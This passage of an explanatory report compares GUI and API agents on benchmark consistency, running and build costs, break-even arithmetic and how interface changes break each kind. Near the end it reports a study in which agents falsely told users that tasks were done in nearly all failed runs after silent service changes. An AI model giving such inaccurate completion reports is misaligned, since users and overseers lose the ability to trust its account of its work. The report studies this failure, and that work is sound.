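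To measure the effect, the researchers had GPT-5 rewrite the instructions to state what the verifier would check. In two other tests, they kept the original instructions and let the agent retry up to five times. After each failure, the agent was told only that it had failed in one test, while in the other a simulated user told it what was wrong. The table gives pass^3.

| Model | Original | Clarified | Told only that it failed | Told what was wrong |
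|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% | 66.8% | 70.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 49.6% | 63.4% |

For GPT-5, clarifying the instruction beforehand helped slightly more than allowing retries without an explanation. Kimi gained much more from the retries.

Clarifying instructions would help ordinary users less than it helped here, because the rewriting also corrected for faults in the benchmark. One task asked for the addresses of five self-service machines, but its verifier accepted exactly three. When the clarified version asked for three, agents went from succeeding in none of three runs to succeeding in all three. In another task, the user wanted "Dim screen when inactive" switched off. Claude switched it off, but the verifier checked a different setting, which controls how long the computer waits before it counts as idle.

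An API would not remove the ambiguity in a user's request. If it had separate functions for the document's font and the application's default font, the agent would have to choose between them, but it could still choose the one the user did not mean.

Even with clear instructions, agents sometimes followed different strategies on different runs, and some strategies were more fragile than others. The researchers compared successful and failed runs of each task and used the comparison to write advice for the agent's next runs. After two rounds, GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 57.6% to 65.1% and Kimi's from 38.2% to 42.4%, while Claude's fell from 67.3% to 66.2%. The researchers suspect Claude's score fell because it often solved tasks with code, whose effects did not show in the screenshots used to write the advice. The method also requires a record of which earlier runs succeeded, which here came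 from the verifier.

### The same task through both interfaces

None of these experiments included an API agent. Reflex's *Computer use is 45x More Expensive Than Structured APIs* compared an API agent with a GUI agent on one task in an online shop's administration panel. Several customers were named Smith, and the agent had to pick the one who had ordered most often. It then had to accept every review from this customer that was still pending, and change the status of the customer's latest pending order to delivered. Both agents used Claude Sonnet. The GUI agent worked from screenshots, and the API agent called the functions that the panel's own buttons trigger.

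With the same short instruction, the API agent finished in eight calls. The GUI agent accepted one of four pending reviews and moved on because it never scrolled down to the other three. Reflex then wrote it a 14-step walkthrough that named the menu items, tabs and fields to use, and with this help it completed the task. The figures below show the resources it used, as averages with standard deviations, which measure how far runs typically fall from the average.

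| | GUI agent, 3 runs | API agent, 5 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Steps or calls | 53 ± 13 | 8 ± 0 |
| Time | 1,003 ± 254 s | 19.7 ± 2.8 s |
| Input tokens | 550,976 ± 178,849 | 12,151 ± 27 |
| Output tokens | 37,962 ± 10,850 | 934 ± 41 |

The GUI agent took between 43 and 68 steps per run and used 407,000 to 751,000 input tokens, the units of text or image for which model providers charge. Relative to the average, the spread in input was about 32% for the GUI agent and 0.2% for the API agent. The API agent's time varied more than its input, by 14%. Claude Haiku, a smaller model, also needed exactly eight calls through the API and averaged 7.7 seconds.

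Reflex's own notes list differences between the agents besides the interface, although Reflex describes the interface as the only one. The GUI agent ran on browser-use, a browser-automation package, and the API agent ran on a short program written for the test. Only the GUI agent's instructions included a walkthrough, which probably helped it finish. The API agent had a small set of functions that suited the job, and the panel's database was small.

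Reflex also sells the tool that generated the API, so it has an interest in the result. The test covered only one task. Three runs are too few to estimate the spread well, and five runs without a failure are far too few to show that failures are rare.

These problems probably don't explain all of the difference in cost, because it is so large. The more general claim that the interface sets the number of steps is weaker, since GPT-5.4 needed far fewer steps than Claude Sonnet 4.6 when using the screen on OpenComputer. The missed reviews were also partly due to the model, since a person using the panel would have known to scroll.

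### API agents vary too

A single function call is very repeatable. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, gave three models 150 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether a model chooses the right functions and parameters. Each request was repeated ten times at temperature zero, and the result changed for only one, three and four of the 150 requests in the three models.

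The few differences between runs may come from the provider's servers. A server processes many requests together, and the number it processes at once can change how it rounds intermediate results. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can decide which one the model picks.

Chen and colleagues also reworded the requests without changing their meaning, for example by removing extra spaces or adding a line that told the model to use its functions. Average scores barely changed, but different requests passed. They reported that rewording had 11 to 58 times the effect of rerunning the same wording. That ratio seems to compare the spread of individual results with the spread of the overall score, which is naturally much smaller. When both effects are calculated from their figures on the same scale, two wordings gave different results on about 1% to 4% of requests, and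 two runs of the same wording did so on about 0.1% to 1%. For one of the three models, rewording made hardly any difference.

Longer jobs give such differences more chances to matter. Rabanser and colleagues tested API agents on the airline tasks of τ-bench, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and looks up or changes bookings. According to *CAST* (2026), a paper on training agents that call functions, the airline tasks offer 13 functions, six of which change data. Rabanser and colleagues used the 26 tasks without known errors, ran each one five times, and set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it. These are five of the 13 agents listed in Princeton University's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*:

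| Completion rate | Outcome | Choice of actions | Order of actions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83.1% | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| 80.8% | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| 78.5% | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| 65.4% | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 32.1% | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

Even the best agent, with an outcome score of 0.77, must have had mixed results on about a quarter to a third of the tasks. The score of 0.31 implies mixed results on at least 70% of the tasks. The agent in the last row is among the steadier ones mainly because it fails so often.

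All of the agents chose similar kinds of actions from run to run, but the order of those actions varied more. Some of the variation may come from the simulated customer, who probably words some requests differently each time, and real customers would vary more.

Rabanser and colleagues also tested the models on GAIA, a set of research questions that requires browsing the web and working with files. They found less consistency there and suggest that τ-bench's more structured set of actions makes agents more consistent. That fits the scores for path and cost but does not seem to fit the outcome scores, which average about 0.73 over both benchmarks and 0.52 on the airline tasks alone. A fixed set of functions may make an agent's path and cost more consistent without making its outcomes equally consistent.

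More capable models don't always give more consistent results. In the same tests, smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can do a task in more ways. Princeton University also reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors on GAIA but no more reliable.

API agents also vary between runs in other tests. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model trained for such work had a pass^1 of 81.6% and a pass^4 of 56.1% on the retail tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the benchmark to Southeast Asian languages, measures consistency by dividing the repeated-run rate by the single-run rate. By that measure, the LOGIGEN model scores 0.69 over four runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a GUI agent on OSWorld scores 0.87 over three. The tasks, models and numbers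 of runs all differ, so these scores can't rank the two interfaces, but they do show that calling functions is not enough to make an agent repeatable.

The newest models' results still vary from one run to the next. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), agents had to work out an unknown circuit by experimenting on its pins, a task very different from office work. GPT-6 Astra passed both runs on only five of 18 tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 on six. For each model, the scores of the two runs differed by about 15 or 16 points on average.

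### Do small errors add up?

A common argument for API agents is that they take fewer steps and so have fewer chances to go wrong. Suppose that each step has a 99% chance of being right and that any error ruins the task. A task of N steps then succeeds with probability 0.99ᴺ. For the step counts in the Reflex test, that gives

0.99⁸ = 0.92  and  0.99⁵³ = 0.59

The same agent would complete 92% of its attempts through the API and 59% through the screen, even though it is equally skilled at each step. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and cannot be repaired, and neither assumption fits the evidence well.

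If errors were independent and tasks were about equally long, every task would have about the same chance of success. GPT-5's single-run success rate on OSWorld was 57.6%, close to the 59% in the example. An agent with that chance on every task would complete practically all of them at least once in ten runs, and fewer than 1% of them every time. GPT-5 completed 78% at least once and 36% every time. Its failures were concentrated in certain tasks, as one would expect if it misunderstood an instruction or did not know how to use a feature. Differences in task length probably explain some of this, but at a 99% success rate per step, a task would need hundreds of steps before the agent almost always failed.

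A run that starts badly tends to go on badly, whereas in the simple model the chance of error at step 40 doesn't depend on what happened before. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) ran a set of tasks 50 times each, from τ²-bench and two other benchmarks for agents that call functions. They kept only tasks with mixed results, so their data can't show how common such tasks are. But a program that compared the actions and replies in a run with those of earlier runs could often tell which runs would succeed, in many cases long before the end. In the best case, it ranked a random successful run above a random failed one 95% of the time.

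Agents can also repair many errors. A GUI agent that opens the wrong menu can close it again, and an API agent that receives an error message can correct the call. Kimi's pass^3 on OSWorld rose by 14 points when it was told after each failure only that it had failed and could try again, though most users have no verifier to tell the agent that. Rabanser and colleagues injected faults such as timeouts into 20% of function calls, and most models did almost as well as before. However, their test program retried the failed calls itself, and its settings imply that only about 2% of calls would have returned a fault to the agent. The result is therefore weaker evidence that agents can recover on their own.

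There is also no reason to expect the same 99% for both agents, because their steps differ. Many of the GUI agent's 53 steps only scroll or look, while one API call can change a whole order. Some failures also have little to do with the number of steps. In Reflex's first attempt, the GUI agent missed three reviews because it assumed that it had seen them all, a mistake it could have made in a run of any length.

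## What does it take to build each kind?

An API agent usually takes more programming up front, because somebody has to supply the functions it calls. A GUI agent can work with an application as it is, but it needs a machine to run on, a way to log in and often detailed instructions. Developers can now generate many functions automatically, which makes an API agent much less work to build if they have a good specification or the source code.

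### The work for an API agent

An API agent needs endpoints, the addresses where a service accepts particular requests. Many online services already publish them as a REST API, a set of operations that programs call through ordinary web requests. *From REST to MCP* (Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues, 2025) examined official MCP servers listed in July 2025. Of the 114 servers that could be analyzed, 88.6% used the vendor's REST API for some or all of their tools. Of the 87 that used it for all of their tools, 92% did little more than forward calls and return the replies. If a service has no endpoint for a job, someone with access to its code has to write one.

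The agent also has to prove that it is allowed to use the service. Nearly half of those 87 servers use an API key, a secret string that the developer copies into a configuration file. About a tenth use OAuth, in which the user approves access on a login page and the agent receives a token. In both cases a person usually does the setup once, so the agent rarely has to handle a login page.

Each function then needs a tool schema. GitHub's endpoint for searching code repositories, for example, takes the search text as "q". GitHub's MCP tool renames it "query", adds a short description and marks the tool as read-only. The model relies on the description to choose a function. Mastouri and colleagues cite a study of 856 MCP tools in which 56% had descriptions that did not make their purpose clear.

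The developer also decides what the agent reads when a call fails. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (Shi, Pang and Li, 2026) describes an agent that used a text command to search a simulated shop for "men's dress shirts". The apostrophe ended the quoted text too early, so the program rejected the command. It returned an error message saying that a closing quotation mark was missing, that nothing had changed and that the agent could try again, and explaining how to quote text. With only an error code, the agent would have had to guess what was wrong, but after this message it dropped the apostrophe and the search worked.

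Finally, developers have to choose which of an API's functions to expose to the agent. GitHub's MCP server had 51 tools for an API with more than 600 operations, and Slack's had 8 for more than 200. Across 42 services, Mastouri and colleagues found that the median server exposed 19% of the available operations. For APIs with more than 300 operations, the median was 6%. One reason to be selective is that models choose less accurately from a long list. Developers mostly kept functions that retrieve information and left out those that delete things or manage users, permissions and settings, which is a sensible precaution but limits what the agent can do.

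### The work for a GUI agent

A GUI agent needs a computer with a screen. This is usually a virtual machine or a separate browser, so that the agent doesn't share a mouse and keyboard with its user. Agents running in parallel each need their own virtual machine or browser. The scaffolding captures the screen and often shrinks the image before the model reads it. If it does, it has to convert the model's coordinates back to the original scale, and an error in that conversion makes the clicks miss.

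A GUI agent faces the same login page as a person. *Beyond the Browser*, a post by Emergence, a company that develops agents for businesses, names two obstacles: single sign-on, where one company login opens many services, and multi-factor authentication, which may require a code from somebody's phone. A person can log in beforehand and leave the session open, but the agent will need help again when the session expires. Emergence gave the agents in its own test all the necessary passwords and keys, so its success rates don't reflect the work of arranging access.

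The model has to be good enough at grounding and work with the scaffolding. Claude Haiku could not complete Reflex's shop task through the screen because it did not reliably produce the output format that browser-use required, so the failure is weak evidence of how well Haiku reads a screen.

Pages also take time to load. A fixed delay wastes time on fast pages and is too short for slow ones, so developers often make the scaffolding wait for a certain element to appear or for network traffic to stop. Mastouri and colleagues ran into this problem when they wrote a program to read API documentation. The program had to open each page in a browser, expand folded sections, scroll down to load the rest and wait for network traffic to stop.

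Writing the task instructions can take the most work. Reflex counts each of the 14 steps in its walkthrough as engineering work not included in token costs. Such detail does not always help, as the rewritten instructions in the 440-task study showed. A walkthrough may be most useful where the agent would otherwise overlook something, such as reviews further down a page.

### When no API exists

When software has no API, a developer's options depend mainly on who controls the software. A company that owns the code can add endpoints. An outsider may still be able to use another route. Of the 114 MCP servers, 13 used no REST API and instead worked through routes such as a database connection or a program on the user's own computer. If no such route exists, the agent has to work through the screen.

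The developer can then use a GUI agent or wrap a screen workflow in a function, as in Zhang and colleagues' accounting example. With a wrapper, the developer, rather than the agent, has to work out the clicks, choose the function's inputs and make it detect when the application has failed. A wrapper makes most sense for a job that many people repeat in the same way. If a job comes up only twice a year, it is easier to let the agent navigate the menus itself.

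### Generating functions from a specification

Many services describe their REST API in an OpenAPI specification, a standard file that lists every operation and its parameters. Mastouri and colleagues built AutoMCP, which turns such a file into an MCP server and, in its basic form, creates one tool per operation. They generated servers for 77 APIs and had Claude call a sample of 2,190 tools. Of these, 1,666 (76%) worked, meaning the call succeeded and had the intended effect. The researchers told Claude which tool to call and supplied valid inputs each time, so the result does not show how often an agent would choose the right tool by itself.

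For 59 of the APIs, every sampled tool worked. For most of the other 18, all or nearly all failed because the specification was wrong about something every call needed. All 151 sampled tools for Stripe, a payment service, failed for this reason, as did all 81 for GitHub.

| Fault in the specification | APIs | Sampled tools affected |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication missing or wrong | 8 | 416 |
| Server address incomplete or invalid | 7 | 149 |
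| Required header or token prefix not mentioned | 5 | 121 |
| Protected operation marked as public | 2 | 24 |
| Wrong parameter type | 1 | 4 |

Some APIs had more than one fault, so they are counted in more than one row. Notion, for example, requires an API version in every request, but its specification did not mention this.

A repair program compared the specifications with the services' documentation and had GPT-4.1 write corrections for the three most common faults. Of its 19 corrections for real faults, 16 were right. In two of the others, the documentation gave no usable server address and the model filled in a placeholder. The researchers report that 2,063 of the sampled tools (94.2%) worked after the repairs. More than half of the gain came from Stripe and GitHub. The repairs also broke ten working tools, so a developer still has to test a generated server.

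A working server can still have too many tools. AutoMCP generated 8,890 tools for the 77 APIs, with a median of 73 per API. The researchers reduced the median to 49 by merging similar tools and dropping the kinds that developers usually omit. The official servers based on REST APIs had a median of 18, so people still keep far fewer tools than the program does.

### Generating functions from the application itself

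An application without a published API still contains code that carries out its actions. When somebody clicks a button, the program runs an event handler, the function attached to that button. Reflex's framework can turn these handlers into endpoints automatically. For the shop test, Reflex's staff added about thirty lines of code to give the agent clearly named functions, such as list_customers and update_order. This takes very little effort, but it only works for applications built with the framework. Reflex recommends GUI agents for software that the user does not control.

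CLI-Anything, which supplied the commands for the 440-task study, covers a wider range of programs. According to the project's *Making ALL Software Agent-Native*, it scans the source code, matches GUI actions to the functions behind them, then designs commands, writes tests and documentation, and installs the result. The project's paper, *CLI-Anything* (2026), stresses that the commands operate the real application rather than imitate it.

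The resulting commands may leave out a lot. *CUA-Universe* (2026), which offers agents both a screen and commands, lists 46 commands for the image editor GIMP. They cover layers, filters and exports, but can draw only text and rectangles. CLI-Anything's commands had only 37.6% coverage before Zhou and colleagues repaired them. Coverage is a stricter standard than the one used for AutoMCP's 76%, which is based on whether the generated tools work, not whether users need others.

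*AXIS* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) generated functions by having an agent explore Microsoft Word. The agent started with six basic actions and 347 Word files, and either followed Word's help pages or made up its own exercises. Other agents turned useful sequences of steps into code and searched Word's documentation for API calls that could replace the clicks. The system then checked the code's structure and ran it in Word with various inputs.

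AXIS ended up with 73 functions. On 50 Word tasks, it succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 52% for a GUI agent, and took half as long. Both agents used a GPT-4o model from May 2024, so current agents would probably score differently. Some of the tasks came from Microsoft's Word website, which may overlap with the help pages AXIS had practiced on. The method also benefited from Word's extensive API. In a program without one, exploration could still produce reusable functions, but they would have to work by clicking through the interface.

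### The same functions in two forms

Even with a fixed set of functions, a developer has to decide how to present them to the model. Shi and colleagues offered the same operations in two forms, MCP tools and text commands, with the same program behind both. An MCP call names a tool and lists its arguments in a structured format, while a text command puts the name and arguments on one line. Both versions count as API agents because the agents could use only a fixed set of commands.

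The researchers tested six models in three text-based simulations: household chores (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and science experiments (ScienceWorld). Each cell gives the score with MCP tools, then with commands.

| Model | Household | Shopping | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 41.8, 44.8 | 64.1, 58.3 | 37.9, 41.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.1, 44.8 | 56.8, 59.5 | 53.0, 46.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.1, 56.7 | 64.4, 59.5 | 35.1, 39.5 |
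| Qwen3-32B | 78.4, 73.9 | 65.7, 61.6 | 60.7, 61.3 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 95.5, 99.3 | 83.5, 83.0 | 75.3, 77.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 67.2, 56.7 | 83.3, 84.5 | 54.0, 51.2 |

Neither form was better overall. MCP tools led in eight of the 18 comparisons and commands in ten. Half of the differences were under four points, which could be chance with 100 to 134 tasks in each simulation. Qwen3-14B scored 37 points higher with commands on household tasks, a gap much too large to be chance, but it did better with MCP tools on shopping tasks.

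The model's attempts failed at the same rate in both forms, 22.6%, so more frequent errors do not explain that gap. The model seems to have chosen different actions, or recovered less well from its mistakes, when it was given the same operations as MCP tools instead of commands. It also needed about 57 model calls per task with MCP tools, compared with 47 with commands.

In other cases the model chose a sensible action but wrote it incorrectly. Shi and colleagues therefore built a controller that, after certain errors, has the model settle on an action and then lets it correct only how the action is written. The controller raised Gemini's score by 0.8 to 9.0 points in all three simulations and in both forms.

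None of the six models was among the most capable of 2026, and the scores of the strongest, DeepSeek, never differed by more than four points between the two formats. Still, the study gives developers a reason to test a format with the model they plan to use, and it means that a low score for an API agent may come partly from how its functions were presented.

### When does an API pay for itself?

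If an API agent costs more to build but less to run, it pays for itself after

N = F / (c_GUI − c_API)

runs, where F is the extra cost of building it and c is the cost of one run. The average token counts from Reflex's shop task give an example. Assume that the model costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens:

c_GUI = 0.550976 × 2 + 0.037962 × 10 = $1.48

c_API = 0.012151 × 2 + 0.000934 × 10 = $0.03

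If the API costs an extra $5,000 to build, it pays for itself after about 3,450 runs. That takes five weeks for a job that runs a hundred times a day, and more than nine years for one that runs once a day. The $5,000 is only an assumption. If a framework generates the endpoints and the extra work costs $50, the API pays for itself after 35 runs.

The result changes a lot with other assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Runs needed |
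|---|---|
| None | 3,450 |
| The API agent's model is free | 3,370 |
| API upkeep costs $500 a month more, with 1,000 runs a month | 5,270 |
| The GUI agent needs half as many tokens | 7,070 |
| 80% of the GUI agent's input is cached, at a tenth of the price | 7,640 |
| All tokens cost a tenth as much | 34,530 |

Upkeep matters most for jobs that run rarely. If upkeep adds $500 a month, an API that handles fewer than about 345 runs a month never pays for itself. But GUI agents need upkeep too, and if theirs costs more than the API's, the API pays off sooner than in the basic calculation.

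With caching, a provider charges less for input that repeats the beginning of an earlier request. This can make a GUI agent much cheaper to run, because the agent resends much of its history at every step. Scaffolding that deletes old screenshots changes that history, so some of the discount is lost.

Cheaper models strengthen the case for a GUI agent if the cost of building the API stays the same, because the API agent then saves less money per run. An API agent can often use a smaller model, such as Haiku on the shop task, but this hardly changes the comparison because its runs already cost so little. But cheaper coding agents can reduce the cost of building the API.

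The calculation leaves out time, and the GUI agent's runs take much longer. That may not matter overnight, but it does if a customer is waiting. The calculation also assumes that the API is used only for the shop task. The same functions can serve other jobs in the administration panel, and every run of those jobs counts toward the total, whereas the 14-step walkthrough helps with only one job.

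## What happens when the service changes?

The upkeep in that calculation depends on how often the service changes and how each change affects the agent. When a vendor redesigns a page, a GUI agent can often still use the new version, and an API agent is usually unaffected. But APIs also change, and some changes make an agent produce a wrong result without an error message.

### The same change through both agents

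The table shows how several kinds of change affect the calendar and shop tasks from earlier sections. The first five are changes to the screen, and the rest are changes to the API. The examples are invented. "Silent" means the agent gets a plausible result and no error message.

| Change | GUI agent | API agent |
|---|---|---|
| The Save button moves | Finds it in the next screenshot, or clicks the wrong thing | No effect |
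| "Save" now stores a draft, and "Publish" creates the event | May click Save and report success (silent) | No effect |
| A pop-up covers the form | Closes it, or types into it by mistake | No effect |
| A confirmation page now follows Save | May stop one step too early (silent) | No effect, unless the server also demands confirmation |
| The button for marking orders as delivered disappears | Looks for another route, or gives up | Can still mark them if the function remains |
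| The API gains an optional field | No effect | Old calls still work, with a default value filled in |
| The API renames "attendees" to "guests" | No effect | Gets an error, or creates an event without guests (silent) |
| The vendor shuts down an old API version | No effect | Gets an error on every call |
| In the API, priority 1 changes from highest to lowest | Still sees "Highest" on the page | Sets the wrong priority (silent) |
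| The API returns 20 orders at a time instead of 100 | No effect | May overlook the rest (silent) |

Most of these changes affect only one of the agents, because a vendor that changes its API normally updates its own pages to match. A change to the service itself causes problems for both agents, for example when the shop no longer lets staff accept reviews.

New limits and prices can affect either agent. If a service limits calls per minute, an API agent that exceeds the limit usually gets an error code and can wait. A higher price per call doesn't change the replies, so it shows up only on the bill. A GUI agent doesn't make these calls itself, but a redesign that adds steps raises the cost of running its model.

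An error message doesn't always let the agent recover. If the vendor has shut down an API version, the agent may understand the error, but a developer still has to rewrite the functions. The message is still useful because it lets somebody know about the failure.

### Why a redesign breaks a recorded script

Companies automated on-screen work with robotic process automation (RPA) long before language models. A typical RPA script replays a fixed series of steps and finds each control by a clue such as its position, internal name or a stored image. If the vendor moves the Save button or renames it in the page's code, the script may stop or click whatever is now in that place.

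A GUI agent works from the goal and the current screen. It looks for a control that would save the event, so it can still find the button if it has moved to a different corner or has a new label such as "Done". It can also close a pop-up that its instructions didn't cover.

*TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tested web agents on an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions with the same content and tasks but designs modeled on different eras of the web. Clicks recorded on one version did not carry over to another, but written plans did. People refined a plan for each training task while using only one version of the site. A stronger agent then followed these plans on the various versions and completed 757 of 768 tasks. That agent also received the expected answers, so its success rate is weak evidence of how well it would do alone.

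Training can reduce this flexibility. Ishmam and Marino trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, on successful runs and tested it on all six versions. Version 1 has the oldest design, and version 5 is typical of today's web. The agent read the accessibility tree. The table shows the percentage of tasks it completed.

| Training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None on these sites | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
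| Version 1 only | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

Training the agent only on version 1 hardly helped on that version and halved its success rate on version 5, so it had become more like a recorded script. Training it on five versions helped on all five and on the sixth, which it had not seen.

Saved workflows can have a similar effect. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) cites a test called SKILL.nb, in which agents that reused remembered web workflows lost 11 to 14 points when the interface changed.

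### How well GUI agents cope with a different screen

The effect of a new design depends partly on what the agent reads. In TimeWarp, the model Qwen3-VL-8B completed 20.4% to 27.8% of tasks across the six versions when it read the page's code. When it used screenshots with numbered controls, it completed 2.6% to 21.4% and did worst on the oldest design. The code had changed less than the appearance. People completed about 97% of the tasks on every version.

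The model had no experience with an earlier version in either case, so the results show how hard each design was for it to use. That is slightly different from how well an agent adjusts when a familiar site changes. The models tested were also small open models, far weaker than the leading GUI agents of 2026.

According to web.dev's guide *Build agent-friendly websites*, many current agents take a list of controls from the page's structure and accessibility tree, then compare it with a screenshot. A change that disrupts one source may leave the other intact, but it can also create a mismatch between them. For example, if a developer replaces a standard button with a generic element styled to look like one, the screenshot stays the same, but the page's structure no longer identifies it as a button.

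*OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su et al., 2025) tested smaller changes to six simple apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a shop. Seven agents were given 15 short tasks, such as adding milk to a to-do list, and the apps were varied in eight ways. Four variations changed colors or fonts. The other four made the text longer, misleading or adversarial, or translated it into German. The study includes more than 10,000 runs.

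Its best-known result is that the average success rate of Kimi-VL, a small open model, ranged from 63% to 4% depending on the variation. That result is weak evidence about redesigns, because Kimi-VL did worst with German or adversarial text. UI-TARS, which works only from screenshots, is a better example because it did noticeably worse with a dark theme, while the other agents did not. Claude Sonnet 4 completed the message-sending task between 20% and 75% of the time, depending on the variation.

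None of the eight variations moved a button or changed the order of steps, so OpenApps probably understates the effect of a full redesign. But it may overstate the effect on newer models, because the ones it tested date from 2024 and 2025. When researchers altered the look of the OSWorld desktop, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost only about six points. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) also notes that the apps in OpenApps are synthetic and lack the depth of commercial software.

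### Are APIs more stable than screens?

Zhang and colleagues write in their comparison that an API agent is easy to maintain as long as the API provider maintains versioning. This is a more careful claim than the common one that APIs, unlike screens, are stable. Versioning means that a provider releases changes under a new version number and keeps the old version running for a time, so existing calls continue to work. Providers differ in how well they keep to this policy.

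According to *DeltaMCP* (2026), Microsoft publishes versioned specifications for its Azure cloud services, and those for the service in that study go back to 2015. *Continuous API Evolution in Heterogenous Enterprise Software Systems* (2021) cites one study that found mostly compatible changes to web APIs, such as added fields. It also cites studies of less orderly practice, in which developers complained that providers gave poor notice of changes or had no standard procedure for them.

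Developers also have less control over a web API than over a software library. They can keep an old copy of a library for years, but they can't keep using an old version of a web API after the provider shuts it down. *Microservice API Evolution in Practice* (2023) cites a 2013 study that found REST APIs more prone to change than Java library APIs. The 2023 paper also reports that some providers run several versions at once and others only one.

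Even a provider with good documentation may change what a call requires. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) cites changelog entries showing that Stripe renamed a parameter for settlement timing and replaced its methods for upcoming invoices.

MCP servers add another layer that can change. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) compared 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026. A tool's input schema changed from one release to the next in 1,197 cases, and 617 of these changes (52%) made some previously valid calls invalid. The share was 28% for the official reference servers and 53% for popular servers from other developers. In about 800 more cases, the tool's description changed but its schema did not. One release can change dozens of tools, so these percentages are not estimates for MCP servers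 in general.

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) followed 515 servers over a longer history. Of the tools in the first releases, 32.5% had changed by the latest release and another 22.1% no longer existed. The researchers also checked servers hosted on Smithery, a platform for MCP servers, every week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. They found these servers by keyword search, so the decline may not apply to servers run by large companies.

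These figures show that many of the functions agents use change often. None of these studies counted changes to screens, so we can't tell from them whether APIs change more often than screens.

### How well API agents cope with changed functions

A schema change is less of a problem for an API agent than for an ordinary program. The program repeats the call its developer wrote, while the agent normally receives the current tool schema and can write a new call to match. A GUI agent has the same advantage over an RPA script.

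Agents seem to cope with simple changes. When Rabanser and colleagues altered naming conventions and data formats in the tool interfaces, most of the 15 models they tested did about as well as before. They caution that these alterations are only a small part of what agents meet in practice.

MCPEvol-Bench made larger changes. Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote the code of 123 MCP servers in several rounds, adding, merging, removing or redescribing tools while trying to preserve what the servers could do. Twelve models attempted 201 tasks with the original servers and two later versions, and a language model scored the results from 1 to 10. After five rounds, GPT-5.4's average had fallen from 7.23 to 6.24 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 7.22 to 6.18. Claude Opus 4.6's average fell less, from 7.15 to 6.77.

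Adding tools lowered scores the most, by almost a point, while removing tools or parameters made little difference. One small change of wording caused a failure without an error. A user wanted the morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. The original tool accepted city names and returned trains from every station. After its description was rewritten to mention that another tool could look up station codes, the agent looked up the codes, searched for trains between just two stations and missed the trains at other stations.

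Liu and colleagues interpret the lower scores as difficulty in adapting. However, each run started without memory of earlier versions, so the agents had nothing to adapt from. The tasks may have suited the original servers better, because the researchers wrote them for those servers and kept the ones that agents could complete. A further test with real servers supports this explanation. GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 with current releases and 6.63 with older ones. If newer versions were inherently harder, it should have scored higher with the older ones.

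### Changes that produce no error

An agent that remembers how it used a tool may not notice that the tool has changed. To test this, Xu and colleagues built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. In one case, the calendar's field for participants changed from "attendees" to "guests". An agent completed a task, the service changed without notice, and the agent received a similar task. If the agent repeated its old call, the service replied that it had accepted the call but ignored or misread the part that had changed.

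Each cell gives the percentage of final tasks that the agents completed. Incomplete documentation gave the range of a number, such as 1 to 4 for priority, but not which end was highest.

| Documentation | No earlier task | Earlier task, same version | Earlier task, other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 63 | 100 | 23 |
| Complete | 88–100 | 100 | 26–49 |

Experience was very useful while the service stayed the same but harmful after it changed. Agents with experience searched the documentation before acting in at most 6% of runs. Even when the tool schema they were given listed the new field or value, they succeeded only 49% of the time. In 347 of the 348 runs that failed with complete documentation, the agents told the user that the task was done. None of the six models came from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the strongest agents may check more often.

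Xu and colleagues designed their services to accept outdated calls, but real services do this too. They cite *SilentProbe*, a study in which four of five production endpoints ignored an unrecognized parameter. Without triggering an error, calls could break 44 of the 61 rules that appeared only in the written documentation, but none of the 111 rules that a program could check against the schema.

Some changes reverse the meaning of an API call that is still valid. In Todoist, a task manager, priority 1 is the highest in some of the API documentation and MCP servers, and priority 4 is the highest in others. An API agent that switches between them could mark an urgent task as unimportant. A GUI agent is safer here because it would normally choose a priority by its label rather than the API's number.

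A default value can also change. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, compared two releases of GitHub's MCP server. If an agent asks for a new repository and gives only a name, version 1.3 makes the repository public and version 1.4 makes it private. During a gradual update, an agent could read the description from version 1.4 while its call runs on a server still using 1.3. A default can also change while a call waits for a person's approval. When Kim and Kang tested this with an invented tool, all 12 waiting calls ran with the new default.

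A tool's behavior can also change while its description stays the same. Kim and Kang found two releases of DBHub, a database server, that offered the same tool with the same schema. In read-only mode, the older release let a certain call change the database, while the newer one rejected it.

*Accepted but Wrong* (Kraishan, 2026) tested agents on tools with deliberately added faults and found that the agents flagged plausible wrong values far less often than explicit error messages. A GUI agent can also miss this kind of failure if it doesn't check the screen.

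### Keeping an agent up to date

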